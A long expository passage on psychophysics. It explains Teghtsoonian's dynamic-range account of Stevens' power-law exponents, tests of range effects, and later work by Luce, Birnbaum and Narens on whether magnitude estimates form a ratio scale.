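Robert Teghtsoonian offered a rival explanation in 1971, and Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian (1997) later restated and tested it in *Range of acceptable stimulus intensities*. It starts from the dynamic range of each sense, the span of intensities to which the sense can respond in a graded way. The eye and the ear can distinguish intensities over a ratio of at least millions to one. The width of an object held between finger and thumb cannot vary by much more than 100 to 1, and the current of a shock to the fingertips can vary only about threefold.

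Teghtsoonian's main conjecture is that all these unequal physical ranges produce the same range of sensation. The loudest tolerable sound, on this view, stands in the same ratio to the faintest audible one as the strongest tolerable shock does to the weakest detectable one. If C is that ratio and R is the dynamic range, then a sensation that follows a power law must grow by the factor C while the stimulus grows by the factor R. So C = R^b, where b is the exponent, and

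b = log C / log R

A sense with a narrow dynamic range must have a large exponent to fit the whole span of sensation into that range. The sense organ therefore determines the exponent, but the exponent indicates how wide a range of intensities the sense covers.

Poulton's table contained the ranges that experimenters had used, and nobody had measured the dynamic ranges. Teghtsoonian assumed that experimenters who want to explore a sense thoroughly choose nearly the widest range that is practical, and that the same experimenter will end up covering about the same proportion of every dynamic range. The experimental ranges can then stand in for the dynamic ranges, with a smaller constant in place of log C. Averaged over 21 studies by Stevens and his associates, this constant was 1.53 when the logarithms are to base 10, so

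exponent = 1.53 / log₁₀(stimulus range)

Since 10^1.53 is about 34, the strongest sensation in a typical experiment was about 34 times the weakest. If Stevens' ranges covered 75% of the dynamic range on a logarithmic scale, the strongest sensation across the full dynamic range would be about 100 times the weakest.

Poulton's account leads to the same formula. If observers always spread a 34-fold span of numbers over the stimuli, the exponent is 1.53 divided by the logarithm of the range. But Poulton thought the range of the stimuli produces the exponent, whereas Teghtsoonian thought the sense being tested produces the exponent and also limits the range an experimenter can use.

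### Applying the formula to Poulton's table

The formula applies only if the range and the exponent refer to the same physical quantity, and for loudness in Poulton's table they do not. He converted Stevens' range of 70 decibels into a ratio of 10 million to 1, which is a ratio of sound energies, but the exponent of 0.60 is for sound pressure, whose range is only about 3,160 to 1. Poulton himself warns in his introduction that a slope changes when one switches from pressure to energy. The rows for loudness in one ear, vibration and vocal effort have the same mismatch. The exponent of 0.95 for vibration refers to amplitude, and the exponent of 1.10 for vocal effort refers to the sound pressure of the voice.

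The table below uses the pressure range for loudness.

| Sensation | Stimulus range | Exponent from the formula | Stevens' exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.50 |
| Warmth | 5.9 | 1.98 | 1.50 |
| Cold | 9.2 | 1.59 | 1.00 |
| Force of handgrip | 10 | 1.53 | 1.70 |
| Heaviness | 10.1 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| Length of a line | 27.8 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Smell of coffee | 80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
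| Visual area | 188 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Loudness (both ears, pressure) | 3,160 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Brightness (patch of light) | 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

With the energy range, the formula would give 0.22 for loudness, little more than a third of the observed exponent.

Changing the units in all four rows strengthens the relation. Tau goes from about −0.65 to −0.7, and the Pearson correlation between the exponent and 1 divided by the logarithm of the range rises from 0.91 to 0.935. The average of exponent × log range over the 21 senses falls from 1.84 to 1.53. Teghtsoonian also published 0.935 and 1.53, so he very probably worked from the same experiments as Poulton and matched the units first.

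One constant predicts 21 exponents quite well, but the fit is looser than a correlation of 0.935 suggests. Shock is far from the other senses on both axes, and without it the correlation drops to 0.86. Multiplying each exponent by the logarithm of its range gives the logarithm of the span of numbers that the fitted line covers. If the constant held exactly, that span would be about 34-fold in every experiment, but it is about 9-fold for cold and 126-fold for loudness. Some scatter is expected on either account, since experimenters do not all choose the same proportion of the dynamic range and observers do not all use the same numbers. The two explanations could therefore both be partly right.

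The table does not support either explanation over the other. To tell them apart, a researcher has to break the link between range and sense, either by varying the range within one sense or by finding a case where the formula fails.

### Changing the range within one sense

If observers always spread the same span of numbers over the stimuli, doubling the logarithmic range halves the exponent. A listener with an exponent of 0.60 over a 40-decibel range should have an exponent of 0.30 over an 80-decibel range. If the exponent instead depends on the dynamic range of hearing, it should stay at 0.60, because the listener's dynamic range is the same in both experiments.

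The results fall between these predictions. Rubin reports that Poulton and Teghtsoonian at first disagreed about whether the important range was the one in the experiment or the one a person meets over a lifetime. In 1973 Teghtsoonian showed that both matter, but that changing the range within one sense cannot change the exponent by as much as exponents differ between senses. Poulton accepted this in 1975 but still held that the exponent is a product of range effects.

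The Teghtsoonians repeated the test in 1978 with loudness and distance. According to Fagot and Pokorny, observers made magnitude estimates without a standard, and the range systematically affected the exponent for both. The Teghtsoonians fitted the results with a model based on the ratios between stimuli and the ratios between answers. In theory, a researcher can use the model to remove the effect of the range and recover an exponent that belongs to the sense. The exponent from any single experiment would therefore need correcting before it could describe the sense.

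A pure range account fails most clearly for visual contrast. *A power law for perceived contrast in human vision* reports an exponent of about 0.7 for both a tenfold and a hundredfold range of contrasts. If observers had used the same span of numbers for both, the wider range would have halved the exponent. They must have used about a 5-fold span for the narrow range and a 25-fold span for the wide one.

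Most of these experiments widened the range by spacing the stimuli further apart, which confounded range with spacing and left few stimuli common to the narrow and wide sets. Ward, Armstrong and Golestani (1996), in *Intensity resolution and subjective magnitude in psychophysical scaling*, avoided both problems by placing the same six tones, from 61 to 76 decibels in steps of 3, in the middle of two sets of ten. The narrow set added two neighbouring tones at each end, for a range of 55 to 82 decibels, and the wide set added two distant tones at each end, for a range of 40 to 97. Six students rated loudness from 1 to 10, six gave numbers without a standard by Zwislocki and Goodman's method, and six adjusted a light to match the loudness. Each student judged one set on the first day and the other on the second, with about 60 judgments of each tone per day.

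All three methods gave a smaller exponent for the wide set. In estimation and matching, the average answers to the six shared tones were also lower. A 70-decibel tone therefore got a different number depending on which other tones the student heard that day, although the method is supposed to give each stimulus one fixed value. The matching group used no numbers, so habits with numbers cannot be the whole cause. But a person could spread light settings over the tones just as easily as numbers.

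The students also confused the six tones with one another more often when those tones were part of the wide set. Lockhead's *Absolute Judgments Are Relative* describes a similar result from an experiment with three tones. Two of the tones stayed the same while the experimenters changed the third, and the further away the third was, the more variable the answers to the other two became. Lockhead had first explained this by analogy with a microscope, which shows less detail when it takes in a wider field.

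He later gave up the analogy, because the same loss of precision appears within a single session, on trials where the tone differs greatly from the one before. He concluded that people compare each stimulus with their memory of the last few, and that judgments of wide sets are less precise because the jumps between stimuli are bigger. This explains the variability of the answers better than it explains the exponent. In the equation that Cross fitted to loudness judgments, the previous tone lowers the slope by a constant amount, whatever the range. Such comparisons could make the exponent depend on range only if the effect of the previous tone changed with the size of the jump.

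Part of the range effect may arise in hearing itself. Parker and Schneider asked people which of two loudness differences was larger, so nobody gave numbers. In separate conditions, the same listeners judged a full set of 15 tones from 23 to 95 decibels, only the softest ten, and only the loudest ten. The calculated loudness curve was the same for the full set and the loudest ten, but more curved for the softest ten. Removing the loud tones thus changed how the quiet ones sounded relative to each other. A habit of stretching answers to fit the set should have affected both short sets. One possible explanation is that the ear or brain becomes less sensitive when loud sounds are likely. In that case the range effect would be more than the bias Poulton supposed, and the exponent would not be a fixed property of hearing.

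### Letting observers choose the range

Teghtsoonian's account assumes that Stevens chose narrow ranges for shock and wide ones for sound because the senses required it. In their 1997 experiment, the Teghtsoonians had observers choose the ranges. Twenty people, who had all taken part in an earlier study matching handgrip to loudness, adjusted five kinds of stimulus to the weakest and strongest levels they would find "acceptable and reasonably comfortable" in such a study. They turned a knob for tones and shocks, asked the experimenter to add weight to a box or remove it, and squeezed or sniffed as gently and as hard as they were willing to.

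In a second session at least two days later, the same people did magnitude production with nine numbers from 1 to 35. The Teghtsoonians then compared the exponents from this task with those the formula gives for each accepted range.

| Sensation | Accepted range (median) | Exponent from the formula | Exponent from magnitude production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 166 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Heaviness | 13 | 1.37 | 1.42 |
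| Vigour of a sniff | 7.8 | 1.72 | 2.13 |
| Force of handgrip | 7.1 | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| Electric shock | 3.2 | 3.06 | 2.62 |

The constant came from Stevens' experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, and the Teghtsoonians did not adjust it, so this agreement is more convincing than the earlier table. It also shows that Stevens' ranges were not peculiar to him, since people with no theory to defend also accepted a narrow range of shock and a wide range of sound.

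The experiment is less convincing as evidence for a constant span of sensation, because the Teghtsoonians chose the numbers, 1 to 35, to cover 1.53 logarithmic units, the same figure as the constant in the formula. If an observer simply matches 1 to the weakest comfortable stimulus and 35 to the strongest, the exponent must be 1.53 divided by the logarithm of the comfortable range. The formula will then be exactly right even if the person's sensations cover quite different spans for shock and for sound. The instructions made this kind of matching more likely, because the Teghtsoonians told observers in the second session that they would not need to go beyond a reasonably comfortable range.

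The Teghtsoonians saw part of this problem. They pointed out that nobody could know the range of numbers while judging the first of the five sensations, so the exponents from that task should be free of the effect. The exponents for people who judged a sensation first and for those who judged it later were, respectively, 0.79 and 0.67 for loudness, 1.69 and 1.73 for handgrip, and 2.21 and 2.76 for shock. None of the differences was significant, but only four or five people judged each sensation first, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

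The Teghtsoonians also compared their exponents with those from earlier magnitude production studies. The earlier values were reasonably close to theirs, at 0.67 and 0.79 for loudness, 1.91 for handgrip and 2.68 for shock. But the two loudness studies had used almost the same range of numbers, so they can't show what would happen with a different range. A better test would give some people numbers from 1 to 10 and others numbers from 1 to 1,000. If the comfortable range fixes the answers, the second group's exponents should be three times the first group's. For sniffing, the only earlier exponent was 0.8, from magnitude estimation. The Teghtsoonians found 2.13 and called the difference worrisome.

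The formula also requires observers to accept about the same proportion of every dynamic range. For sound, they accepted a median range of 44 decibels, a little over a third of the 120 or so between the threshold of hearing and pain. For shock to the forearm, they accepted a 3.2-fold range, which is about all that the Teghtsoonians allow for shock to the fingertips. If Stevens' exponents held over the whole of both dynamic ranges, the loudest sound would be about 4,000 times as loud as the faintest, while the strongest shock would feel only about 47 times as strong as the weakest. The Teghtsoonians call the idea that subjective range differs between senses the variable subjective range model, and think that Stevens took it for granted. They object to measuring dynamic ranges directly because both ends are hard to define, which also weakens this comparison.

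Marks raised the narrower question of whether the comfortable range was special. He suggested that if observers had instead produced a "very weak" and a "very strong" stimulus for each sense, those ranges might have predicted the exponents equally well. The Teghtsoonians agreed that this was likely if the words corresponded to the same span of sensation.

### Judging how common words are

Rubin looked for a case that would make the formula fail. People can estimate how often words occur in English, and their estimates follow a power function of the true frequency, with an exponent of about 0.70. For that exponent, the formula predicts that the word frequencies should cover a range of about 150 to 1, but in the experiment that produced it the range was 300,000 to 1. The product of the exponent and the logarithm of the range was 3.83 instead of 1.53, so the observers' numbers must have spanned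 nearly 7,000 to 1.

Rubin took this as evidence against Poulton. If people spread the same span of numbers over any set of stimuli, they should do so for words too. Teghtsoonian's theory concerns the senses, and people may judge the frequency of words on some other scale. The result therefore does not contradict his theory, but it gives the theory little support because the theory makes no prediction about words.

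However, Rubin also gives an exponent of only 0.34 for three-letter words, from an older set of data. In the comparison task from the same source, the frequencies ran from about 1 to 75,000. If the exponent came from words over that range, multiplying it by the log of the range gives 1.66, which is close to Teghtsoonian's constant and consistent with people using a fixed span of numbers. The two sets of words thus suggest spans of about 7,000 to 1 and about 45 to 1, and words are an exception only if the larger span is correct.

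Rubin had a second argument, which uses just noticeable differences. With k for the Weber fraction, Ekman's equation gives the fraction e that each of these steps adds to the sensation:

e = (1 + k)^b − 1

where b is the exponent. Teghtsoonian calculated e for several senses and found that it was always about 3%, between 0.026 and 0.034, although k and b varied greatly. If every sense has the same span of sensation and the same smallest noticeable step, every sense also has the same number of steps from bottom to top. With steps of 3% and a span of 100 to 1, there are about 156.

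Rubin measured k for word frequency himself. Twelve undergraduates judged which was more common, a word that occurs about 100 times in a million or one that occurs from 1 to 199 times. He found a k of 3.3, so a word had to be more than four times as common as another before they reliably noticed the difference. With an exponent of 0.70, e is about 1.8, or 60 times the value for the senses, so equal steps of 3% do not carry over to words. They may not hold for every sense either. Rubin gives 0.25, for the intensity of odours, as the largest Weber fraction for a sense. With Stevens' exponent of 0.55 for the smell of coffee, this makes e about 13%, though the two figures may come from different odours.

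In 1974 Teghtsoonian restated the theory without mentioning sensation magnitude. In this version, if a person judges a light and a sound to be equally intense, raising both by the same number of just noticeable differences should leave them seeming equal. Rubin notes that the 3% is then the Weber fraction for numbers, the smallest proportional change in a number that an observer treats as a difference. This version predicts which stimuli people will match without requiring sensation to be a power function of intensity, so a follower of Fechner could accept it and still hold that sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity.

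### The strongest sensations again

Poulton's evidence that the exponents do not predict the strongest sensations fits Teghtsoonian's theory rather well. If every sense covers the same span of sensation, the loudest sound, the brightest light and the severest shock are all equally far above their thresholds. People should then give them similar numbers, unrelated to the exponents, so the theory predicts a tau near zero.

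Dynamic range also avoids the problem with units that had stopped Poulton. It is the ratio of the strongest stimulus to the weakest, so it is the same whether lengths are measured in microns or light years. Poulton could not compare the strongest stimuli of different senses, but he could in principle have compared the ratio of each to its threshold.

Besides a low correlation, the theory requires the top numbers to be about equal, but the medians ranged from 42 for the smell of coffee to 1,070 for shock. Poulton found that the numbers for shock were reliably higher than those for every other sense, and that the numbers for coffee and roughness were reliably lower than those for the other six. The five in between, from 100 for cold and hardness to 740 for loudness, did not differ reliably. In the direct comparisons, people rated the brightest light, the loudest noise and the greatest warmth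 about equal, as the theory requires, although Stevens' exponents for the three are 0.33, 0.60 and 1.50. But they rated the severest shock much higher than both the light and the warmth.

Some of the exceptions may be compatible with a constant span. The strongest smell of coffee is probably not the strongest smell a person can experience, so the coffee group may have imagined a smell well below the top of the range. The most severe shock a person can imagine may be far beyond the strongest anyone would tolerate in a laboratory, where the range is only about threefold. These explanations are guesses. Each person in the main experiment also gave a single number, in a unit they chose.

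The data allow a rough comparison of the theories. If the span of sensation differs between senses, the span in each of Stevens' experiments should roughly indicate it. That span is the exponent times the logarithm of the range, which is Poulton's equation with the experimental range in place of the top stimulus. Across the eight senses, the tau between this product and the median top numbers is about 0.4, compared with 0.15 for the exponent alone and 0.04 for the range alone. The correlation is in the direction that a variable span predicts, but with only eight senses it could easily have arisen by chance.

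## Tests of whether magnitude estimates form a ratio scale, 1959 to 2016

Stevens assumed that an observer who calls one tone 20 and another 10 has judged the ratio between their loudnesses. The dispute about range concerned what determines the exponent and did not settle whether this assumption was correct. From 1959, a few mathematical psychologists worked out what the assumption implied about people's judgments and looked for implications that an experiment could contradict.

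### Luce's theorem on possible laws

In *On the Possible Psychophysical Laws* (1959), Luce asked which laws could connect a stimulus to a sensation if both have ratio scales. His premise was about units. A physicist may state sound pressure in pascals or micropascals, and nothing about the listener changes. Luce therefore required that a new unit for the stimulus should do nothing to the sensation scale except change its unit. If f is the law that turns intensity I into sensation magnitude, multiplying every intensity by k must multiply every sensation magnitude by one factor, K(k):

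f(k × I) = K(k) × f(I)

If changing the unit of stimulus intensity can change only the unit of sensation, the relation between them must be a power function, f(I) = a × I^b. Luce derived the power function from this condition, without any data. Stevens had relied on the same mathematics, but he started from his finding that equal stimulus ratios produced equal ratios between the numbers people gave.

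Under Fechner's logarithm, a new stimulus unit adds a constant to every sensation magnitude, because log(k × I) = log k + log I. An interval scale permits this, but a ratio scale does not. If sensation has only an interval scale, Luce's requirement allows either a logarithm or a power function with a constant added.

Narens and Mausfeld (1992) compare this reasoning to dimensional analysis in physics, where physicists discard a proposed formula if it stops being true when the units change from feet to metres. Falmagne and Narens (1983) showed that conventions of this kind leave very few possible forms for an unknown law. But the theorem has a gap, which William Rozeboom identified in 1962. Many laws contain a constant with its own units. Fechner's formula is K × log(I/I₀), where I₀ is the threshold. Switching from pascals to micropascals multiplies both I and I₀ by a million, so the ratio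 and the law stay the same. A logarithmic law is therefore compatible with a ratio scale of sensation, as long as it includes the threshold.

Even without that gap, the theorem would not have helped Stevens much. A ratio scale of sensation, together with the rule about units, implies a power function, but the converse is not true, and a magnitude estimation experiment can establish only the power function. MacKay's imaginary observer, for example, responds to everything logarithmically, yet calls out numbers that fit a power law perfectly.

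A power law fits loudness estimates just as well if a researcher squares them all or takes their square roots, and any of the three sets could be a ratio scale of loudness. But a tone must rise by 10 decibels to double in loudness on the original scale, 5 on the squared scale and 20 on the square-root scale.

### What settles the question in physics

Physicists have the same freedom in principle. They could square every object's mass in kilograms and call the result its mass. The new numbers would keep objects in the same order and equal ratios equal. But two 1-kilogram bags weighed together would have a mass of 4 instead of 2, and the formulas for density, momentum and kinetic energy would have to change.

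In 1972 Luce argued that psychophysics lacks the kind of laws that connect physical quantities. Simple equations relate mass, length, time and energy, so a few base units determine the units of the others. Loudness appeared in no such equation, so squaring its values would not have complicated any law.

Luce also stressed differences between people, which make such an equation harder to write. Lengths in inches and centimetres differ by a constant factor of 2.54, but converting the numbers of a listener with an exponent of 0.15 into those of a listener with an exponent of 0.55 requires raising them to the power 3.7, not multiplying them by a constant. An equation containing loudness would therefore need a separate exponent for each person. Cross-modality matching links the senses to one another, but its predictions stay the same when all the exponents are multiplied by a common factor.

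### Separating the sense from the numbers

One reply is that listeners may hear sounds the same way but use numbers differently to report them. Attneave argued that the published exponent is the product of two exponents, one for the sense and one for the use of numbers, and that judgments of single stimuli cannot separate them.

Curtis, Attneave and Harrington saw in 1968 that judgments of differences could separate how a sense responds to a stimulus from how an observer assigns numbers to the sensation. An observer who estimates the difference between two weights subtracts one sensation from the other before choosing a number.

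| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensation produced by a weight w | w | w² |
| Number chosen for a sensation S | S² | S |
| Numbers for 10, 20 and 30 grams | 100, 400, 900 | 100, 400, 900 |
| Number for the difference between 10 and 20 grams | 100 | 300 |
| Number for the difference between 20 and 30 grams | 100 | 500 |

The two give identical numbers for single weights, and only their judgments of differences tell them apart.

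Ten students lifted eight weights from 10 to 310 grams and gave a number for each weight and for the difference in each of the 28 pairs. The judgments of pairs gave exponents of 0.645 for the sensation of weight and 1.141 for the use of numbers. Their product, 0.736, is very close to the 0.746 from the same students' judgments of single weights. Attneave's original exponent of 0.4 for the apparent size of numbers would have required an exponent of 2.5 for the use of numbers instead of 1.141.

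The students' exponents for the use of numbers varied much more, from 0.71 to 1.92, than their sensory exponents, which ran from 0.48 to 0.79. Exponents of the published kind had about four times the variance of the sensory exponents. A good part of the variation between people may therefore come from how they use numbers, which would weaken Luce's contrast with physics. In ten later experiments of this type, mostly by Curtis and Stanley Rule, the exponent for the use of numbers ranged from 1.1 to 2.1 and averaged 1.47.

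All of these figures depend on people subtracting sensations when asked for a difference but not when asked for a magnitude or a ratio.

### One comparison or two

In 1961 the psychologist Warren Torgerson doubted that magnitude estimates form a ratio scale. He suggested that people perceive a single relation between two stimuli and describe it as a difference or a ratio depending on the question. Some of his evidence came from Garner's experiment, in which listeners adjusted a tone to lie between two others in loudness, once to make the differences equal and once to make the ratios equal. Thirteen of the 18 listeners chose the same tone both times.

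A stricter test uses many pairs of stimuli. If four sensations have magnitudes of 1, 3, 4 and 7, the pair 4 and 1 has a larger ratio than the pair 7 and 3 but a smaller difference. People who can both divide and subtract sensations should therefore rank the pairs differently when judging ratios than when judging differences.

Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, applied this test to nine experiments on the heaviness of lifted weights, the loudness of tones, pitch over a narrow and a wide range, the darkness of grey papers and of dot patterns, the likableness of adjectives, and how far east or west American cities lie. In every case the pairs fell in very nearly the same order whether people judged "ratios" or "differences".

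Birnbaum also compared two models of the answers. In one, people always subtract. In the other, they divide when asked for ratios, and their numbers grow as the 1.47 power of the ratio, the average exponent that Rule and Curtis had reported. The subtraction model fitted better in all nine experiments. The division model fitted as well only with an exponent above 3, where the two models make almost the same predictions. An exponent that high would contradict separate evidence on how people perceive numbers, which puts it between 1.33 and 1.59.

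With the exponential scale that Birnbaum proposed, answers based on subtraction can look exactly like ratios. If each further step of difference doubles the answer, and the two sensations are s and t, the answer is

2^(s − t) = 2^s / 2^t

and the answers behave like ratios between two quantities, 2^s and 2^t. If s also grows with the logarithm of intensity, as Fechner thought, then 2^s is a power function of intensity. An observer who follows Fechner's law and never judges a ratio would thus hand the experimenter Stevens' law.

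Birnbaum attributed the doubling to the wording of the instructions. Experimenters usually illustrated the task with a series such as 12.5 for "one eighth", 25, 50, 100 for "equal", 200, 400 and 800 for "eight times". Each number is double the one before, but someone who thinks in differences would treat them as equal steps. In an experiment on grey papers, the largest average "ratio" was 531 when the examples ended at 400, and 735 when they ended at 800. The experimenter influenced the size of these observers' answers, as with the Dartmouth students who judged lines.

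The most awkward results for Stevens come from judgments of how easterly cities are. Easterliness has no zero point, so it makes no sense to call Philadelphia eight times as easterly as San Francisco. People gave such answers anyway, and the answers fitted a ratio model well. In *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals* (Rose and Birnbaum, 1975), people divided a line to represent either the ratio or the difference of two printed numbers. The two tasks produced nearly identical divisions, although the participants presumably knew how to calculate a ratio.

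People may still be able to judge some ratios. When researchers asked for ratios of differences, such as how the distance from San Francisco to Denver compares with the distance from San Francisco to Philadelphia, the answers followed a ratio model. When they asked for the difference between such distances, the answers followed a subtraction model. Birnbaum suggested that people divide when the quantity has an obvious zero, as distance does, and subtract otherwise. A study of line lengths also found two operations. Loudness does not clearly fit this explanation, because silence looks like a natural zero, yet all eight listeners in the loudness experiment gave answers close to those the single operation predicts. Later studies found occasional exceptions to the single-operation pattern, including one on loudness.

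Torgerson thought that if people perceive only one relation between two stimuli, experiments cannot settle whether to call it a difference or a ratio, so researchers have to choose. Birnbaum disagreed, because judgments of ratios of differences are consistent only if the underlying comparison is subtraction. This argument assumes that a stimulus produces the same sensation in every task. A defender of ratios can reject that assumption, and Marks did something similar when he proposed separate scales for the strength of sensations and the differences between them.

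### Narens's two conditions

Stevens' assumption remained hard to test directly because any experiment that took observers' numbers literally already relied on it. In 1996 Louis Narens, at the University of California, Irvine, found a way to avoid this problem. He treated words in the instructions, such as "twice" or "three times", only as labels for what the observer does to a stimulus, and asked how those actions must be related if the labels stand for fixed ratios. Researchers can test these relations using only stimulus intensities, which a sound-level meter can measure.

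Magnitude production is the natural task, in which the listener adjusts one tone until it is, say, three times as loud as another. Narens singled out two conditions.

- **Commutativity.** Doubling the loudness of a tone and then tripling the result should lead to the same level as tripling first and then doubling.
- **Multiplicativity.** Both routes should also lead to the level the listener chooses when asked once for a tone six times as loud.

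Take two invented listeners who start from a 40-decibel tone. The one in the middle column follows Stevens' loudness law exactly.

| Instruction | Follows Stevens' law | Makes "six times" too small |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as loud | 50 decibels | 50 decibels |
| Three times as loud | 56 | 56 |
| Twice, then three times | 66 | 66 |
| Three times, then twice | 66 | 66 |
| Six times as loud | 66 | 61 |

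Both listeners satisfy commutativity, because each applies "twice" and "three times" consistently. The listener in the last column fails multiplicativity. If "twice" and "three times" mean 2 and 3 to this listener, "six times" means only about 4.3. It is equally possible that "six times" means 6 and the other two instructions mean more than 2 and 3.

A listener who always multiplies satisfies commutativity, but one who sometimes adds may not. Suppose a listener doubles loudness correctly but adds 3 units when told "three times". From a loudness of 1, doubling and then "tripling" gives 2 and then 5, while the reverse order gives 4 and then 8. Narens proved that if commutativity holds for all such instructions, along with some technical conditions (for example, that a larger number always leads to a stronger stimulus), there is a scale on which every instruction multiplies the sensation by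 a fixed factor. This is formally a ratio scale, but the factor for "twice" need not be 2. If multiplicativity also holds, there is a scale on which "twice" multiplies the sensation by 2 and "six times" by 6. Narens guessed in advance that multiplicativity would fail in most uses of magnitude estimation.

### The experiments

Ellermeier and Faulhammer, at the University of Regensburg, ran the first test on themselves and eight students, using half-second, 1,000-hertz tones at 40 and 55 decibels. A light on a hand-held box showed the ratio to produce, and the listener pressed buttons to make the second tone louder or quieter. Each listener made tones two, three, five, six and seven times as loud as the standard. They also tripled the loudness of tones they had earlier doubled, and doubled the loudness of tones they had earlier tripled. They followed each instruction 15 times.

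Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests, each covering one listener and one starting level. Multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17. For E.M., a typical listener, doubling the loudness from 40 decibels and then tripling it led to 86.5 decibels, tripling and then doubling it led to 86.9, and a single sixfold increase led to 81.9.

On average, the two-step route ended about 5 decibels higher than the single instruction, roughly five times the smallest difference a listener can notice. It was even 3.5 to 4 decibels above the setting for "seven times". Passing a test of this kind means only that the experimenters found no reliable difference. Each average setting was uncertain by almost a decibel, so they would usually have missed a discrepancy of one or two decibels between the two orders. But the same test, with the same sensitivity, easily detected the failures of multiplicativity.

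Two procedural explanations for the gap seem unlikely. One is a bias towards setting tones too loud, which would count twice in the two-step route because it involves two adjustments. Ellermeier and Faulhammer had two listeners first match the standard and then make the match six times as loud, so that both routes had two steps. This raised the setting by only 0.3 to 1.6 decibels, and the gap remained. The other is that the equipment could not play anything above 95 decibels, to protect the listeners' hearing. After a practice session, Ellermeier and Faulhammer had excluded three of the 13 people they recruited because they tended to choose levels above that limit. The limit would hold back the louder two-step settings most and so make the gap smaller.

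Other tasks gave similar results. In a parallel study in Regensburg, Peißner had people adjust the brightness of circles on a screen. Commutativity held for 8 of 11 observers, and multiplicativity failed for 9 of the 10 he then considered. Zimmer (2005), in *Examining the validity of numerical ratios in loudness fractionation*, asked for tones a half, a third and a sixth as loud, which keeps the settings well away from any upper limit. Narens (2006) reports in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture* that commutativity held there too and multiplicativity failed. Ragnar Steingrimsson and Luce confirmed commutativity for listeners who made tones two and three times as loud. Bernasconi and Seri report that by 2016 researchers had rejected multiplicativity for every kind of judgment tested, including contrast, time and the size of circles.

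Commutativity is good evidence that people apply "twice" and "three times" consistently, but weaker evidence that they are judging loudness ratios. A listener could pass the test without comparing loudnesses. For example, a listener might have 90 decibels in mind as the loudest comfortable level, and respond to "twice" by going 40% of the remaining way there and to "three times" by going 60%. From 40 decibels, "twice" leads to 60 and then "three times" to 78. In the other order, "three times" leads to 70 and then "twice" to 78.

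When the standard rose from 40 to 55 decibels, the level E.M. chose as "six times" as loud rose by only 1 to 2.5 decibels. If "six times" always means the same loudness ratio, then 40 and 55 decibels differ in loudness by the same factor as 82 and 84. On Stevens' scale, the first pair differs by a factor of about 2.8 and the second by less than 1.2. Ellermeier and Faulhammer found a milder version of this pattern in the group averages and related it to evidence that loudness grows more steeply at high levels.

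### A common scale for ratios and differences

Narens also used his approach to explain why "ratios" and "differences" come out alike. Suppose F is any consistent rule by which an observer turns one stimulus into a stronger or weaker one, and suppose sensation has a ratio scale on which that rule still holds after a change of unit. Then for any s and t,

F(s × t) = s × F(t)

Setting t to 1 gives F(s) = s × F(1), so F must multiply its input by a constant. This holds whether the instruction is "make it twice as loud" or "make it louder by the difference between these two tones". If one ratio scale covers both kinds of judgment, adding a difference must amount to multiplying, much as Torgerson had conjectured.

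The theorem has a testable consequence, since multiplications can be done in any order. Order matters when multiplication is mixed with addition, as doubling 5 and then adding 3 gives 13, while adding 3 first gives 16. In 2003, Ellermeier, Narens and Dielmann asked six listeners to combine the two kinds of instruction, starting at 65 decibels. The listeners doubled or tripled the loudness, and also raised it by the loudness difference between tones of 50 and 58 decibels or of 50 and 62. The order made no difference for four of them, which fits Birnbaum's single operation. The other two may have been telling ratios from differences, which Narens accepts that some people sometimes do.

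### What the observers' numbers can still measure

Luce and Narens summarised the surviving structure in one equation, which researchers call a separable representation. If an observer judges a stimulus x to be p times as strong as a standard t, then

ψ(x) / ψ(t) = W(p)

Here ψ turns stimulus intensity into sensation magnitude, and W turns the number p into the ratio the observer uses it to represent. In Stevens' law, ψ is a power function and W(p) = p.

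Multiplicativity requires W(2) × W(3) = W(6). Every function of the form W(p) = p^k satisfies this, because 2^k × 3^k = 6^k. Attneave's compressed numbers have that form, and MacKay's logarithmic observer also produces settings that multiply correctly. Passing this test would therefore not have proved Stevens right, but the failure contradicts all three accounts. The distortion of the numbers is therefore more than a simple stretching or squeezing that preserves the power law of the answers.

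The experiments limit what W can be. Ellermeier and Faulhammer calculated that "twice" followed by "three times" amounted to about "nine times", and Narens put it at about 12. The estimates probably differ because of the starting level. Settings from 55 decibels followed a steeper curve than settings from 40, so an overshoot of 5 decibels corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 on the curve from 40 decibels and 2.2 on the curve from 55.

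Luce pointed out in 2005 that W could still be a power function if it contained a constant, W(p) = α × p^k. Two successive instructions then apply α once more than a single instruction does, so the two-step route overshoots by a factor of α. Because W(1) = α, people asked for an equally loud tone should also set it too loud. The two listeners who did the matching task in Regensburg set it 2 to 3 decibels too loud. Ellermeier and Faulhammer attributed this to the other trials, nearly all of which called for a much louder tone. But in 2007 Steingrimsson and Luce also found evidence against W(1) = 1. Most of their observers' results fitted either the power function with a constant or a more flexible curve that the economist Drazen Prelec had devised to describe how people weigh probabilities.

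The equation also leaves the exponent undetermined, because it remains true if every value of ψ and W is squared. Commutativity therefore implies that some scale exists on which the observer's instructions multiply, but not whether the loudness exponent on that scale is 0.3, 0.6 or 1.2. Choosing among these exponents requires another relation that fails when the values are squared, just as the masses of weights in a pan no longer add when they are squared. Luce had found this kind of law missing in 1972.

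Luce's own candidate was the combination of sounds in the two ears, which came close to the operation of addition that Campbell had demanded. Suppose listeners, without assigning any numbers, find that a tone in both ears is as loud as a tone 10 decibels stronger in one ear. If loudness adds across equally sensitive ears, the tone in both ears is twice as loud as the same tone in one. A 10-decibel increase therefore doubles loudness, which gives an exponent of 0.60 for sound pressure. If the match needed only 5 decibels, the exponent would be 1.2. Matching a sound in two ears to a sound in one proved difficult in practice, so Luce, in *Symmetric and Asymmetric Matching of Joint Presentations*, reworked the theory for matches that use the same intensity in both ears.

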